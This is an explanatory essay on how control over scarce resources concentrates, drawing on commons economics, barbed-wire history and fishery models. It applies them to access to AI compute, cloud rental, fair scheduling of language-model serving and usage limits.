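# Exclusionary access to scarce compute and infrastructure: how control concentrates and whether AI is a case of it

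## What does it mean to exclude someone from a scarce shared resource?

Exclusionary access is an arrangement in which one party decides whether others may use a resource they need. The resource can be a pasture, a fishing ground or a road. In artificial intelligence (AI), it can be compute, the processing capacity, measured in chips or chip-hours, that developers use to train and run models. It can also be memory chips, electricity, data, or the interface through which one company's software reaches another's. A firm that controls one of these may be able to keep its competitors short of it. Whether it can, and whether that does harm, depends partly on the type of resource. Economists and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for describing such resources by studying farmland, fisheries and water, long before anyone applied it to computers.

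### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of a unit leaves less for others. Once one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it, whereas another listener can tune in to a radio broadcast without leaving less for anyone else. A good is more excludable the more easily someone can keep others from using it.

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into only two kinds, private goods, which are rival and excludable, and public goods, which are neither. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which members share without using them up and non-members cannot use. In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, which are rival like private goods but hard to exclude people from, like public goods.

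| | Cheap to exclude from | Costly to exclude from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: food, clothing, a car | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a forest, a groundwater basin |
| **Non-rival, at least until crowded** | Club good: a cinema, a streaming service | Public good: national defence, a weather forecast |

The Ostroms also treated both properties as matters of degree, with no sharp line between the table's cells. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), they held that excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the time, so a new device or law can turn a public good into something people can charge for.

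The cost of keeping others out can change a lot, as fence prices on the American Plains show. Farmers there needed fences to keep neighbours' cattle off their crops but had little timber to build them. Hornbeck (2010) reports in *Barbed Wire* that wooden fencing in Iowa cost between $0.91 and $1.31 a rod (about five metres) in 1871. Barbed wire cost $0.60 a rod in 1874, when an Illinois farmer patented its most practical form, and less than $0.30 by 1885. Closing off the same land had become several times cheaper, largely because the price of steel had fallen.

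The law also determines who bears the cost of exclusion. English common law made livestock owners liable for damage by straying animals, so owners had to fence them in. The American colonies reversed the rule, and a farmer without a "lawful fence" had no formal claim to compensation. In 1872 Kansas let its counties switch back to owner liability. Hornbeck finds that similar reforms in some states appear to have had little effect, probably because monitoring damage and collecting payment were difficult on the frontier without a physical barrier, which made the legal right to exclude livestock hard to enforce.

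Exclusion can also become harder. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) describes how, before 1920, the lobstermen of each harbour in Maine kept outsiders off their grounds by cutting the ropes on intruders' traps. After lobstermen put motors on their boats, men in southern Maine who had fished sheltered bays for three summer months could reach open water for much more of the year. The open-water crews cut traps at first, but keeping the newcomers out permanently would have meant a full-scale lobster war, so they tolerated mixed fishing.

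### Stocks, flows and Hardin's pasture

A common-pool resource consists of a stock and the limited flow of units that it yields. The fish population is a stock and the annual catch is a flow; a groundwater basin is a stock and the water that farmers pump is a flow. Many people can use the stock at once, but no two can take the same unit. For a stock that renews itself, the bookkeeping is

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + G(S_t) - H_t$$

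where $S_t$ is the stock in year $t$, $G(S_t)$ is the regrowth that a stock of that size produces, and $H_t$ is everyone's harvest added together. If the harvest stays at or below regrowth, the flow can go on indefinitely. If it runs above regrowth for long, the stock shrinks until regrowth falls as well, and this year's heavy catch comes out of everybody's later ones.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the resulting conflict famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1, because he keeps all the proceeds, but loses only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. With ten herdsmen sharing the damage equally, each gains about 1 and loses 0.1 by adding an animal, so each adds one. When all ten do so, each herdsman's losses add up to 1 and cancel his gain.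 If each extra animal does slightly more than one unit of damage, all the herdsmen end up worse off, even though each still gains by adding his own.

The reasoning holds for a pasture where no herdsman can be excluded and the herdsmen have no agreement among themselves, but it describes most historical commons poorly. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that common property "is not 'everybody's property'" but belongs to a group of co-equal owners, and that people outside the group have no right to use it. On European grazing commons, the owners started and ended the season on the same dates and grazed their animals only in daylight. Each owner needed enough feed of their own to keep the animals through the nights and the winter. Where these limits still left too many animals, the commons used quotas, which the English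 called stinting. A user might be allowed one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese.

Under open access, nobody has the right or the means to keep others out, whereas under common property a defined group owns and governs the resource together and excludes outsiders. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, argue that Hardin failed to distinguish these regimes and also confused the resource with the way people govern it. A village could keep the same pasture, for example, but change the rule that it is open to all. Hardin came to accept much of this criticism. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that, to judge from his critics, his most serious mistake had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged" before "commons". He still thought ruin was inevitable for an unmanaged commons.

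The type of good therefore does not determine who owns it. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether a state, a village, a company or nobody owns it. In a text for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Margaret McKean writes that governments cause problems when they confuse goods with rights and grant unlimited rights to an exhaustible resource, or exclusive rights to something nobody can hold exclusively.

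### Exclusion as one right among five

Schlager and Ostrom divide ownership of a common-pool resource into five rights. Access is the right to enter the resource, and withdrawal is the right to take units out, such as fish or water. Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it. Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. Access and withdrawal let a person use the resource under existing rules, while the other three give authority over the rules. People tend to hold these rights in cumulative bundles.

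| Right | Authorized user | Claimant | Proprietor | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Management | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alienation | No | No | No | Yes |

Their examples come from inshore fishing. Alaskan salmon fishers could freely transfer their permits, but a state commission set the number of permits, so the fishers were authorized users. In Newfoundland, cod fishers drew lots for places to set their traps and let only members of the local community into the draw. They were proprietors because they controlled entry but could not sell that control. Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico, bought and sold plots of the bay, including the right to keep others off, so they were owners.

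The fishers of Valença, Brazil, were claimants who had made good rules for one another but had no authority over anyone else. They had stopped fighting over an estuary by dividing it between different kinds of gear and drawing lots for the order in which they used each spot. The system worked for decades, during which no outsider wanted to fish there. Then the Brazilian government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers did not qualify, but wealthy people nearby did, and they hired crews with no fishing experience. Violence broke out, with shootings and wrecked equipment, and the crews overfished the estuary until they abandoned it.

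The scheme also fits rented computers fairly well. A company that rents processors from a cloud provider is in roughly the same position as the Alaskan fishers. It can log in and run its jobs, and its contract may let it transfer unused hours to another firm. But the provider decides who else gets access and whether the company can renew next year, so a developer can have a great deal of compute without any right of exclusion.

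### Where the inputs of AI belong

Compute reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Chip firms design the processors, and foundries make them with lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Memory makers supply stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which packaging plants mount beside the processor and connect to it. Data-centre operators install the finished hardware with networking, cooling and a power supply. Cloud providers then rent the capacity to developers, though some developers own their machines.

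A chip-hour is rival, because a processor has finite throughput and one job's share of it is unavailable to others. It is also easy to exclude people from using a chip, because whoever holds it controls the network connection through which others send it instructions, and can unplug it as a last resort. Compute is therefore a private good, not a common-pool resource in the strict sense. It also lacks the feedback in the equation above. Apart from wear, running a cluster hard today doesn't reduce the hours it can offer tomorrow, and nobody can save an idle hour for later.

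*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a looser test, under which a resource counts as a commons if unchecked use or neglected upkeep would degrade it in some respect that matters for governance. It therefore treats data, compute, models, evaluation tools and energy all as layers of a commons. The test is a sensible way to find out where people need rules, but it leaves out how hard it is to exclude people, which matters most for the question of who can shut out whom. Garrido-Merchán himself observes that compute is easy to meter and to deny, so exclusion becomes the default.

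Data is non-rival, since copying a dataset leaves the original intact. Its holder can still exclude others by keeping it on a private server or restricting access by contract, and while that exclusion lasts, the data works like a club good. Control is hard to recover after publication. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The same is largely true of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. A company can keep them secret, but it cannot easily recall them after release.

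However, people who can copy an AI system for free may still be unable to use it. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, notes that an openly licensed AI system can stay out of reach for most people because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to run it are concentrated elsewhere. The weights may be non-rival, but using them also requires chips, which are rival.

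A platform interface is the set of commands through which outside software calls on an operating system or an online service. A second app can connect without taking anything from the first until traffic builds up and they slow each other down. Frischmann and colleagues describe roads the same way and add that some users take up more capacity than others, as trucks do compared with cars. An automated agent that sends thousands of requests a minute would, like a truck, be one of the heavier users. Because the platform's owner can also refuse a connection by withholding credentials, the interface is a club good that can become crowded.

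Shared grid capacity comes closest to a common pool. Everyone on a regional grid draws on the same lines and power stations, so a large new load leaves less capacity for everyone else. A utility can refuse to connect a new data centre, but cutting off homes and businesses already on the grid is far harder, legally and politically, and they may all want more power on the same hot afternoon. Garrido-Merchán calls the siting, grid impact and carbon intensity of AI's energy use a classical commons problem. That is slightly too strong for the grid, because utilities meter their customers and can bill them for what they use. The description fits better where a data centre pumps cooling water from an aquifer it shares with farms and towns.

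### Why fisheries still matter for chips

Research on fishing grounds is relevant even if the central input of AI is a private good. A good's place in the table can change, as it did for farmland on the Plains when wire became cheap, so a policy that assumes a fixed level of excludability can go out of date in a few years. The five rights also apply to anything that several parties want to use, and they help distinguish between forms of exclusion. Villagers who limited grazing were bound by their own limits, whereas a cloud provider that rents chips to rival AI developers sets terms for them that it need not apply to itself.

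An open fishery is at risk of overuse because nobody can keep anyone out. With chips, the danger is instead that whoever controls access may be competing with the people seeking it. Studies of commons have long documented what groups did once they could exclude others, including whether exclusion protected the resource or mostly enriched the group.

People can also choose to share a good that they could easily exclude others from using. Frischmann and colleagues define a commons as a way of governing a resource in which community members share it on terms the community sets, even if outsiders would be easy to exclude. Public computing programmes partly fit this definition. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and the EuroHPC initiative in Europe pool publicly funded capacity for broad access. Garrido-Merchán rates public compute initiatives as strong on monitoring but weak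 on collective choice, meaning the users' say in changing the rules. On Schlager and Ostrom's scale, researchers with so little say are authorized users, who can apply for machine time under eligibility rules that someone else sets.

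## How does a tool that blocks others differ from one that lets its owner take more?

An exclusionary tool, such as a fence, lock, access key or exclusive contract, limits other people's access to a resource. A non-exclusionary tool, such as a faster boat, a deeper well or better code, improves its owner's use of the resource. Other people may still end up with less, but only because the owner got there first or took more. A lab, for example, may run short of compute because a competitor is using a lot of it or because a competitor is blocking the lab's access.

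An English court drew much the same line in 1707. In *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, the plaintiff earned good money luring and catching wild ducks at a decoy pond until a neighbour fired guns to frighten the ducks away. The neighbour argued that he had stood on his own land and that nobody owns a wild duck. Chief Justice Holt found for the plaintiff. He reasoned that a man may open a second school in a town and draw pupils from the first, which then suffers a loss but no legal wrong. But the newcomer "must not shoot guns at the scholars of the other school".

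### Five labs and one cluster

In a hypothetical case, five labs, A to E, share a cluster with 100 chip-hours a day, and each wants 30. The cluster runs jobs in the order they arrive. The labs submit at the same pace, so each gets 20.

Suppose lab A rewrites its code so that every chip-hour does twice as much work. It still gets 20 hours, which now do the work of 40, and the others still get 20. If A has no extra work to do, it needs only 15 hours and leaves 5 for the others.

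Suppose instead that A takes on a larger project and writes a script that submits jobs much faster. A then gets 60 hours, and the other four labs get 10 each.

Finally, suppose A holds the administrator's key. A locks B's account without releasing B's slots, so B gets nothing and 20 hours a day go unused.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Labs C, D and E, each | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
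| A doubles its efficiency | 20 (worth 40) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A submits jobs faster | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A locks B's account | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

B loses hours to both the script and the lock, and a fast enough script could take nearly as many as the lock does. A better test than the size of the loss is whether B would get in if there were spare capacity. With the script running, a cluster of 180 hours would meet every lab's demand (60 for A and 30 for each of the others). With the account locked, B would get nothing even from a cluster of 1,000 hours. Buying more chips therefore relieves crowding but not exclusion, which ends only when someone takes the key away from A or limits what A may do with it.

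### When the test misleads

A heavy user can make others wait much longer without blocking them. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) put two clients on one server running a language model. One sent requests at a fixed rate, while the other kept up a much heavier load. Under the researchers' own scheduling program, the lighter client waited 3.2 seconds for its first token, the first fragment of text in a reply. Under SGLang, a popular serving program with no fairness rule, it waited 66 times as long, or about three and a half minutes.

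The heavy client delayed the lighter one without having any power over its access. Its requests filled the batches that the server processed in order of arrival. They also filled the graphics memory, so the server discarded intermediate results it had stored for the lighter client and later had to reload or recompute them. The test correctly classes this as crowding, because a big enough server would remove the delay. But a person who gives up on a chatbot after one minute has still lost access, as they would have if someone had locked the account.

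The opposite error arises when machines stand idle and people still can't get on them, although nobody is trying to keep them off. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, interviewed people who run and fund Britain's shared research computers. Every operator distinguished between occupying a machine and doing useful work on it. Researchers rarely know how long a job will run, and the system kills jobs that overrun, so they ask for more time than they expect to need. Interactive sessions have to stay on to preserve their state, which ties up processors even while nobody is using them. A researcher in the queue would be stuck behind idle chips, though whoever holds them wants only insurance against losing work. (A firm could also reserve capacity to starve a rival.)

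Rate limits produce the same false alarm. Many AI services cap the number of requests a client may send per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that such a cap restricts a busy client even when the server has spare capacity. Read literally, the test counts this as exclusion, even though no client has shut out another.

### Who decides, and about whom

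Idle capacity is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it helps to look at how the refusal works. A's lock applies specifically to B, whereas a cap on requests applies to anyone who reaches it. A can also keep the lock in place for as long as it likes without giving a reason.

That discretion lets A use the lock as a threat. A can demand B's data, or a share in B's project, in exchange for letting B back in. The submission script gives A much less bargaining power. A could offer to slow it down for a fee, but C, D and E might take the freed hours, so A can't promise them to B.

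The philosopher Morris Cohen thought this kind of power was built into ownership. He argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (Cohen, 1927) that the law directly helps owners only to keep others from using what they own, and doesn't guarantee that owners can use it themselves. Anyone who needs the thing must then get the owner's consent, and the owner can ask for obedience in return. Cohen's example was the biblical Jacob, who had to serve Laban because Laban controlled the daughters and cattle that Jacob wanted. Cohen wanted people to judge property law as they would any form of government, but he wasn't arguing against private property, since some compulsion may be necessary to civilized life.

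Cohen also tied the owner's power to how badly the other person needs the thing. A's control over access to its cluster gives A a say in how B runs its business if B has no other cluster to use, but it is only a nuisance if B can rent similar chips elsewhere at a similar price.

*Property and the Right to Exclude* goes further and makes exclusion the defining feature of property, so that anyone who has the right to keep others from a scarce resource has property in it. On that view, the Alaskan salmon fishers whom Schlager and Ostrom counted as authorized users would have no property in the fishery, however much salmon they were entitled to catch.

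In practice, a refusal can show some of these marks and still be part of an effort to ration. According to PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers*, Anthropic blocked outside tools that impersonated its official software to get around the limits on flat-rate subscriptions. The block targeted a kind of software, Anthropic alone decided on it, and it presumably stayed in place even when demand was low. But it also helped ration usage by stopping some subscribers from taking more than their plan allowed.

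### Rationing without a gatekeeper among the users

When there isn't enough for everybody, some rule has to determine who gets what. Several common rules do this without giving one user control over another.

Quotas give each user a fixed amount. DiRAC, a British computing service for theoretical physics, astronomy and cosmology, awards credits through peer review and cancels any that a project has not used by the end of the quarter. According to Zachariadis and colleagues, DiRAC also reviews small projects that use less than half of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. These rules make it harder for a group to hold on to hours that others could use. However, *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed partitions can leave hardware fragmented and underused, so many systems let the shares vary while ensuring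 that no user is starved of resources.

Metering charges users for what they consume, and it works only if the unit reflects the resources used. A limit on requests counts a one-line question the same as a long document. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) proposes entitlements measured in tokens per second, memory and simultaneous requests, with low-priority work filling any spare capacity.

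A provider can also vary usage limits by time of day. In March 2026 Anthropic began using up subscribers' five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, when demand peaked, but left their weekly limits unchanged. TechRadar's *Claude serre la vis sur son utilisation aux heures de pointe* (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. The change gave no subscriber power over another, but it did show Anthropic's power to change the terms after people had signed up.

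Queues and turns settle the order of service. First come, first served favours whoever submits fastest, which is how lab A's script took 60 hours. Under fair queueing, each of $n$ users can claim at least $1/n$ of the capacity, and whatever one user leaves is available to the rest. Sheng and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their scheduler keeps a running total for each client,

$$c_i = w_p n_p + w_q n_q$$

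where $n_p$ and $n_q$ are the client's input and output tokens so far, and $w_p$ and $w_q$ weight them by cost. The next opening goes to the waiting client with the lowest total. The scheduler raises the total of a client who has been away, so that nobody can save up an absence and spend it all at once. Counting tokens matters because requests differ in size. If one client sends requests of 2,000 tokens and another sends requests of 200, alternating between them gives the first client ten times as much service. A scheduler of this kind on the invented cluster would make A's script useless, since A would get 20 hours however fast it submitted.

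A client can receive the same total service as others and still wait a long time. When Bali and colleagues tested this scheduler, the lighter client waited 28 times as long for its first token as it did under their own scheduler. Their stricter rule compares the shared server with one where every client has a guaranteed fair share to itself. A token that would take time $d$ with a guaranteed share must arrive within $d+\delta$ on the shared server, and the operator chooses $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to zero amounts to splitting the machine into fixed parts, which wastes capacity.

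Conversely, a pool can divide capacity fairly in every round and still produce unfair totals. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that maximizing the smallest share in each round can leave members with very different amounts in the long run. It proposes LendRecoup, a mechanism meant to let members who lend capacity early recover it later.

A lottery is simpler than any of these. Newfoundland's cod fishers drew lots for trap sites, and no fisher could influence the draw. The drawback is that places don't necessarily go to those who need them most.

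Somebody still has to choose the rule. Slurm, a program that many research clusters use to schedule jobs, ranks them by a weighted score:

$$\text{priority} = w_{\text{age}}\,\text{Age} + w_{\text{fs}}\,\text{Fairshare} + w_{\text{qos}}\,\text{QoS} + w_{\text{size}}\,\text{Size} + \cdots$$

Age is the time a job has waited, fairshare falls as its owner's recent usage rises, and QoS is the service tier. Administrators, not users, set the weights. Their choice matters once a cluster is busy. In a simulation by Zachariadis and colleagues, replacing first come, first served with a ranking by job size cut the average wait from 113 minutes to 81.

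If lab A competed for the hours and also set the priority weights, it could rank its own jobs so high that B waited indefinitely. B would get in if there were spare capacity, so this would count as crowding under the test. Yet A would be using its discretion against a competitor, much as it did with the lock.

### Barbed wire on the American Plains

Hornbeck set out to measure how cheap barbed wire affected farming on the Plains. Settlers and railways were arriving at the same time as the wire, so a before-and-after comparison would not have isolated the wire's effect.

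Hornbeck instead used differences in the local supply of timber. Farmers near woodland could already fence with wood, buying five or ten acres of trees and hauling the timber up to 15 miles. About 4% of a county had to be wooded for every standard 160-acre farm to have such a plot. Wire made the most difference in counties with almost no trees, where wooden fencing cost more. The price of wire did not vary systematically with woodland.

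The main comparison is therefore between a county with no woodland and one with 6%, using census data from 1870 to 1920 for counties in six states. For an outcome $Y$, such as the share of farmland that farmers had improved by ploughing or clearing it, the estimated effect is in essence

$$(Y^{0\%}_{\text{after}} - Y^{0\%}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{6\%}_{\text{after}} - Y^{6\%}_{\text{before}})$$

Hornbeck also allowed for changes specific to each state in each decade. Wire came into general use between 1880 and 1900, and nearly all new fences used it after that. If wire was the cause, treeless counties should have gained on wooded ones only in those two decades. Counties with 6% woodland should have gained little on counties with 12%, because farmers in both had enough timber.

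| Decade | Relative gain in improved farmland, 0% against 6% woodland (percentage points) | Same, 6% against 12% woodland |
|---|---|---|
| 1870s | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1880s | 10.0 | −0.4 |
| 1890s | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 1900s | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| 1910s | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The pattern fits the prediction closely. Over the two decades the treeless counties gained about 19 percentage points, and the result holds when Hornbeck controls for soil, railways and distance west. The effect on settlement is less certain. The share of county land in farms rose by a relative 26 points, but controls for distance west and distance from St. Louis reduce that to about 15.

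Differences between crops provide a further check. Average crop yields rose 23% more in the treeless counties during the 1880s. All of that gain came from corn, wheat, oats, barley and rye, which cattle ruin by trampling. Yields of hay, which withstands livestock much better, did not change.

A fence also keeps a farmer's own cattle in, so it does more than exclude others. Hornbeck reasoned that if farmers had gained simply by managing their own herds better, they would have raised more cattle and mixed cattle with crops. Instead, the treeless counties became more specialized in one or the other, and their cattle numbers showed no substantial relative increase in the 1880s. Keeping out other people's animals therefore seems to account for much of the effect, though the data cannot fully separate the two benefits.

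Landowning farmers in the treeless counties were the clearest winners. Land values there rose by about 50% during the 1880s relative to counties with 6% woodland. Hornbeck estimates the total gain at $103 million (standard error $32 million), or about 0.9% of US output in 1880.

The wire makers did well too. Joseph Glidden, the farmer who patented the successful design, sold half of the patent for a few hundred dollars. In 1876 the wire manufacturer Washburn & Moen paid $60,000 plus royalties for half of the business, then made enormous profits. The incorporation of the American Steel and Wire Company in 1899 led to a monopoly of the industry.

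Stockmen who had grazed their herds on unfenced land stood to lose. They had opposed laws that would have made them pay for damage to unfenced crops. When fences went up, some of them illegal, farmers and rival stockmen fought over the range in fence-cutting wars that lasted until the late 1880s. Hornbeck does not estimate what the stockmen lost, so the $103 million is a gain to farmers, not a net gain to everyone who had used the land. Cattle numbers in the treeless counties grew moderately after 1890, but county totals cannot show whether the same people still owned the herds.

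## Does exclusion save a shared resource or hand it to one owner?

Economists who study exclusion tend to focus either on its benefits, as Hornbeck did with fences, or on how it harms those who are shut out. Work on fisheries and land mostly treats the power to exclude as a cure for overuse, while the economics of monopoly treats it as a way to sell less at a higher price. Elinor Ostrom and others who studied working commons agreed that a shared resource needs some exclusion but denied that it needs a single owner.

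### The case for an owner

Economists argued for exclusion before Hardin did. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation at sea arose because fishing grounds yielded no economic rent, meaning earnings beyond the cost of labour and equipment. A rich fishing ground ought to earn more than a poor one. But if anyone may fish there, boats keep arriving until the average boat only covers its costs, and the extra earnings disappear. Gordon used this to explain why fishermen stayed poor even where fish were plentiful.

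A year later, Anthony Scott extended the analysis to future seasons in *The Fishery: The Objectives of Sole Ownership*. He saw little difference between common and private property in the short run. Over a longer period a sole owner does better, because fish left in the water still belong to that owner next season, while in an open fishery somebody else catches them.

Hardin did not insist on private ownership. He suggested either selling crowded national parks or keeping them public and allocating entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue, all of which keep someone out. He conceded that private property combined with inheritance was unjust, but wrote that "injustice is preferable to total ruin". Karpoff (2021) criticizes Hardin for blaming overuse on free choice in a finite world, which led Hardin towards coercive regulation. Gordon, Scott and other economists had already traced overuse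 to non-exclusive rights of use.

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) proposed that exclusive rights develop when the gain from making people bear the effects of their own actions exceeds the cost of doing so. His main evidence was the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais, hunters around Quebec. Before the fur trade, they hunted for food and a few furs. Each kill left less for the next hunter, but the effect was too small to matter, and Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s contain no evidence of private hunting land. The trade then made furs valuable, and hunting increased. By 1723 hunters were marking off grounds by cutting their crests into trees, and by the middle of the century these territories were fairly stable.

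Some families on the Labrador Peninsula divided their land into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and kept a tract in the centre as a reserve. One exception to the families' rights allowed a starving man to kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

Hunters on the southwestern plains developed nothing similar. The animals there were worth less commercially than the forest's fur-bearers, and grazing herds wandered too far to be kept on one piece of land. Excluding others was therefore less rewarding and harder to do, at least until cattle and, later, barbed wire arrived. The pattern fits the theory well, although Demsetz acknowledged that a rigorous test would need much more evidence.

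Demsetz also argued for individual over communal ownership. Suppose a farmer wants to stop an engineer from building a dam on communal land. The farmer can pay the engineer to stop, but the engineer can't promise that nobody else will build it. (Lab A had the same difficulty in selling B the hours it freed.) If the land had a private owner, the farmer would need to deal with only one person. Demsetz acknowledged that communal users could in principle agree to restrain themselves. He thought the costs of negotiating and policing such an agreement would be large, though he admitted that nobody had established how large.

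### How a Swiss village kept its pasture

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes communities that had been bearing those costs for centuries. One was Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting. The villagers owned their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately, but held the high summer pastures, forests and irrigation channels in common. Written records of these common arrangements date back to 1224.

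In 1483 the residents of Törbel signed articles that set up an association to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought a farm there did not gain the right to graze the alp or fell timber, and the existing members decided whom to admit. A rule of 1517 also limited the members themselves, barring any citizen from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came largely from a family's own meadows, so free summer grass gave nobody a reason to build up a huge herd.

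A village official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half of the fine, which gave him a good reason to look for violations. Checking also took little extra work. Herdsmen made cheese from the milk of the whole herd, and each family's share depended on how many cows it had sent, so somebody had to count the cows anyway. Owners generally contributed labour or fees in proportion to the number of cows they sent. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and everyone who owned cattle belonged to the association that ran the alp and elected its officials.

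These people understood private property, since they practised it on the land below. Netting argued that they had matched the form of ownership to the land. Common ownership suited ground that had low and unreliable yields per acre and was useful only in large tracts. A family with its own small strip of alp might have found no grass on it in a bad year.

Ostrom looked for specific rules that long-lasting commons shared and found none. She did find more general similarities, which she summarized in eight design principles. Two bear directly on exclusion. First, the boundaries of the resource and the list of people entitled to use it should be clear. Otherwise, users who hold back merely leave more for newcomers. Second, most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. In Törbel, for example, the villagers who voted for the winter-feed rule also had to obey it.

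Ostrom picked these cases because they had lasted, so they show that users can govern a commons without a single owner, but not how often they succeed. The same book describes failures, including the Turkish fisheries of Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, where the fishers never agreed on effective limits. But Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence on common property and found many groups that, like Törbel's villagers, had restricted access and set rules for sustainable use.

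The principle about boundaries requires them to be clear, but not necessarily fair. A newcomer who bought a farm in Törbel was shut out of the alp as completely as if one landlord had owned it.

### The same cut in use can remove waste or cause it

Monopolists restrict use too, and a numerical example helps to explain why economists condemn them for it. Suppose that when $E$ boats work a fishing ground, each lands $12 - E$ fish on average. A boat costs 2 to run and a fish sells for 1. The total gain after costs is

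$$E(12 - E) - 2E = E(10 - E)$$

Under open access, boats join as long as the average catch exceeds the cost of 2, so their number rises to 10. Together they land 20 fish, which just covers their cost. A sole owner would also consider how much each boat takes from the others. An additional boat adds only about $12 - 2E$ to the total catch, so the owner would stop adding boats when this equals 2, at $E = 5$. These five boats land 35 fish, 75% more than the ten boats under open access. They cost 10, leaving a gain of 25.

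In an ordinary market, $Q$ units might sell at a price of $12 - Q$ and cost 2 each to make. Competition pushes the price down to 2, at which firms sell 10 units and make no profit. Buyers gain 50, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. A monopolist would sell 5 units at a price of 7 and earn 25, and the buyers' gain would fall to 12.5. Of the 37.5 they lose, 25 goes to the monopolist, and the other 12.5 disappears because some people who would have paid more than the cost of production go without.

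| | Use | Gain to owner or sellers | Gain to buyers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, open access | 10 | 0 | no change | 0 |
| Fishery, sole owner | 5 | 25 | no change | 25 |
| Market, competition | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Market, monopoly | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The fishery owner and the monopolist solve the same equation, make the same cut and earn the same profit, but adding a tenth unit has different effects in the two cases. A tenth boat lands 2 fish but reduces the other nine boats' catch by 9, so the total catch falls from 27 to 20. A tenth unit on the market lowers the price from 3 to 2, and buyers save what sellers lose on the first nine units. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) argues that competition among firms transfers value to customers, whereas competition among the users of a commons destroys it. We therefore can't tell from an owner's profit of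 25 whether the owner has ended waste or created it.

Exclusion can save a shared resource and hand it to one owner at the same time. The example holds the price of fish at 1, as if many other fisheries supplied the same buyers. If this were the only fishery, its owner could raise the price by landing fewer fish, and would probably run fewer than five boats. Buyers would be worse off than under open access only if the catch fell below 20, which two boats could land. The owner would cut the catch below 20 if, at that level, a 1% increase in price reduced sales by less than about 1.3%, which is quite possible for a food with no close substitute.

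### When the people who lose access also lose income

The crews of the five boats that leave the fishery lose nothing in this example, because the cost of 2 is what they could earn elsewhere. Many people who depend on a commons have no such alternative. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that they can end up worse off under an owner even though total output rises.

FAO's *The distributive impact of privatization* explains the argument with a diagram. People who share an open resource each get the average yield. A private owner who hires them pays each person only what the last worker adds to the total yield, which is less than the average when the resource is crowded.

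Suppose effort on the fishing ground, $E$, is now measured in days of villagers' labour, and the average yield per day is still $12 - E$ fish. The villagers will work 10 days if a day brings in 2 fish, but only 5.5 days if it brings in 1. Under open access they work 10 days and share 20 fish. An outsider then acquires the ground and hires them by the day. At 5.5 days, another day would add $12 - 2(5.5) = 1$ fish to the catch, so the wage settles at 1 fish. The catch rises to 35.75 fish, of which the villagers get 5.5 and the owner 30.25.

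The villagers have 4.5 more days for other things. If the amount they are willing to work rises evenly with the wage, they are still worse off by 7.75 after counting the value of that time. The owner could pay them the 7.75 and keep 22.5, but the arrangement doesn't require it. Weitzman concluded that people without property may have good reason to oppose an efficient reform "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another".

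Demsetz's theory deals with this problem only in passing. In his account of how communal land becomes private, he supposes that titles are distributed at random among the existing individuals, so the people who lose access to the whole receive some land of their own. If an outsider buys the land, they receive nothing. Villagers can lose even if they become the owners. FAO considers a state that sells them the rights at a competitive price and keeps the money, which leaves them worse off because they have paid in advance for the whole gain.

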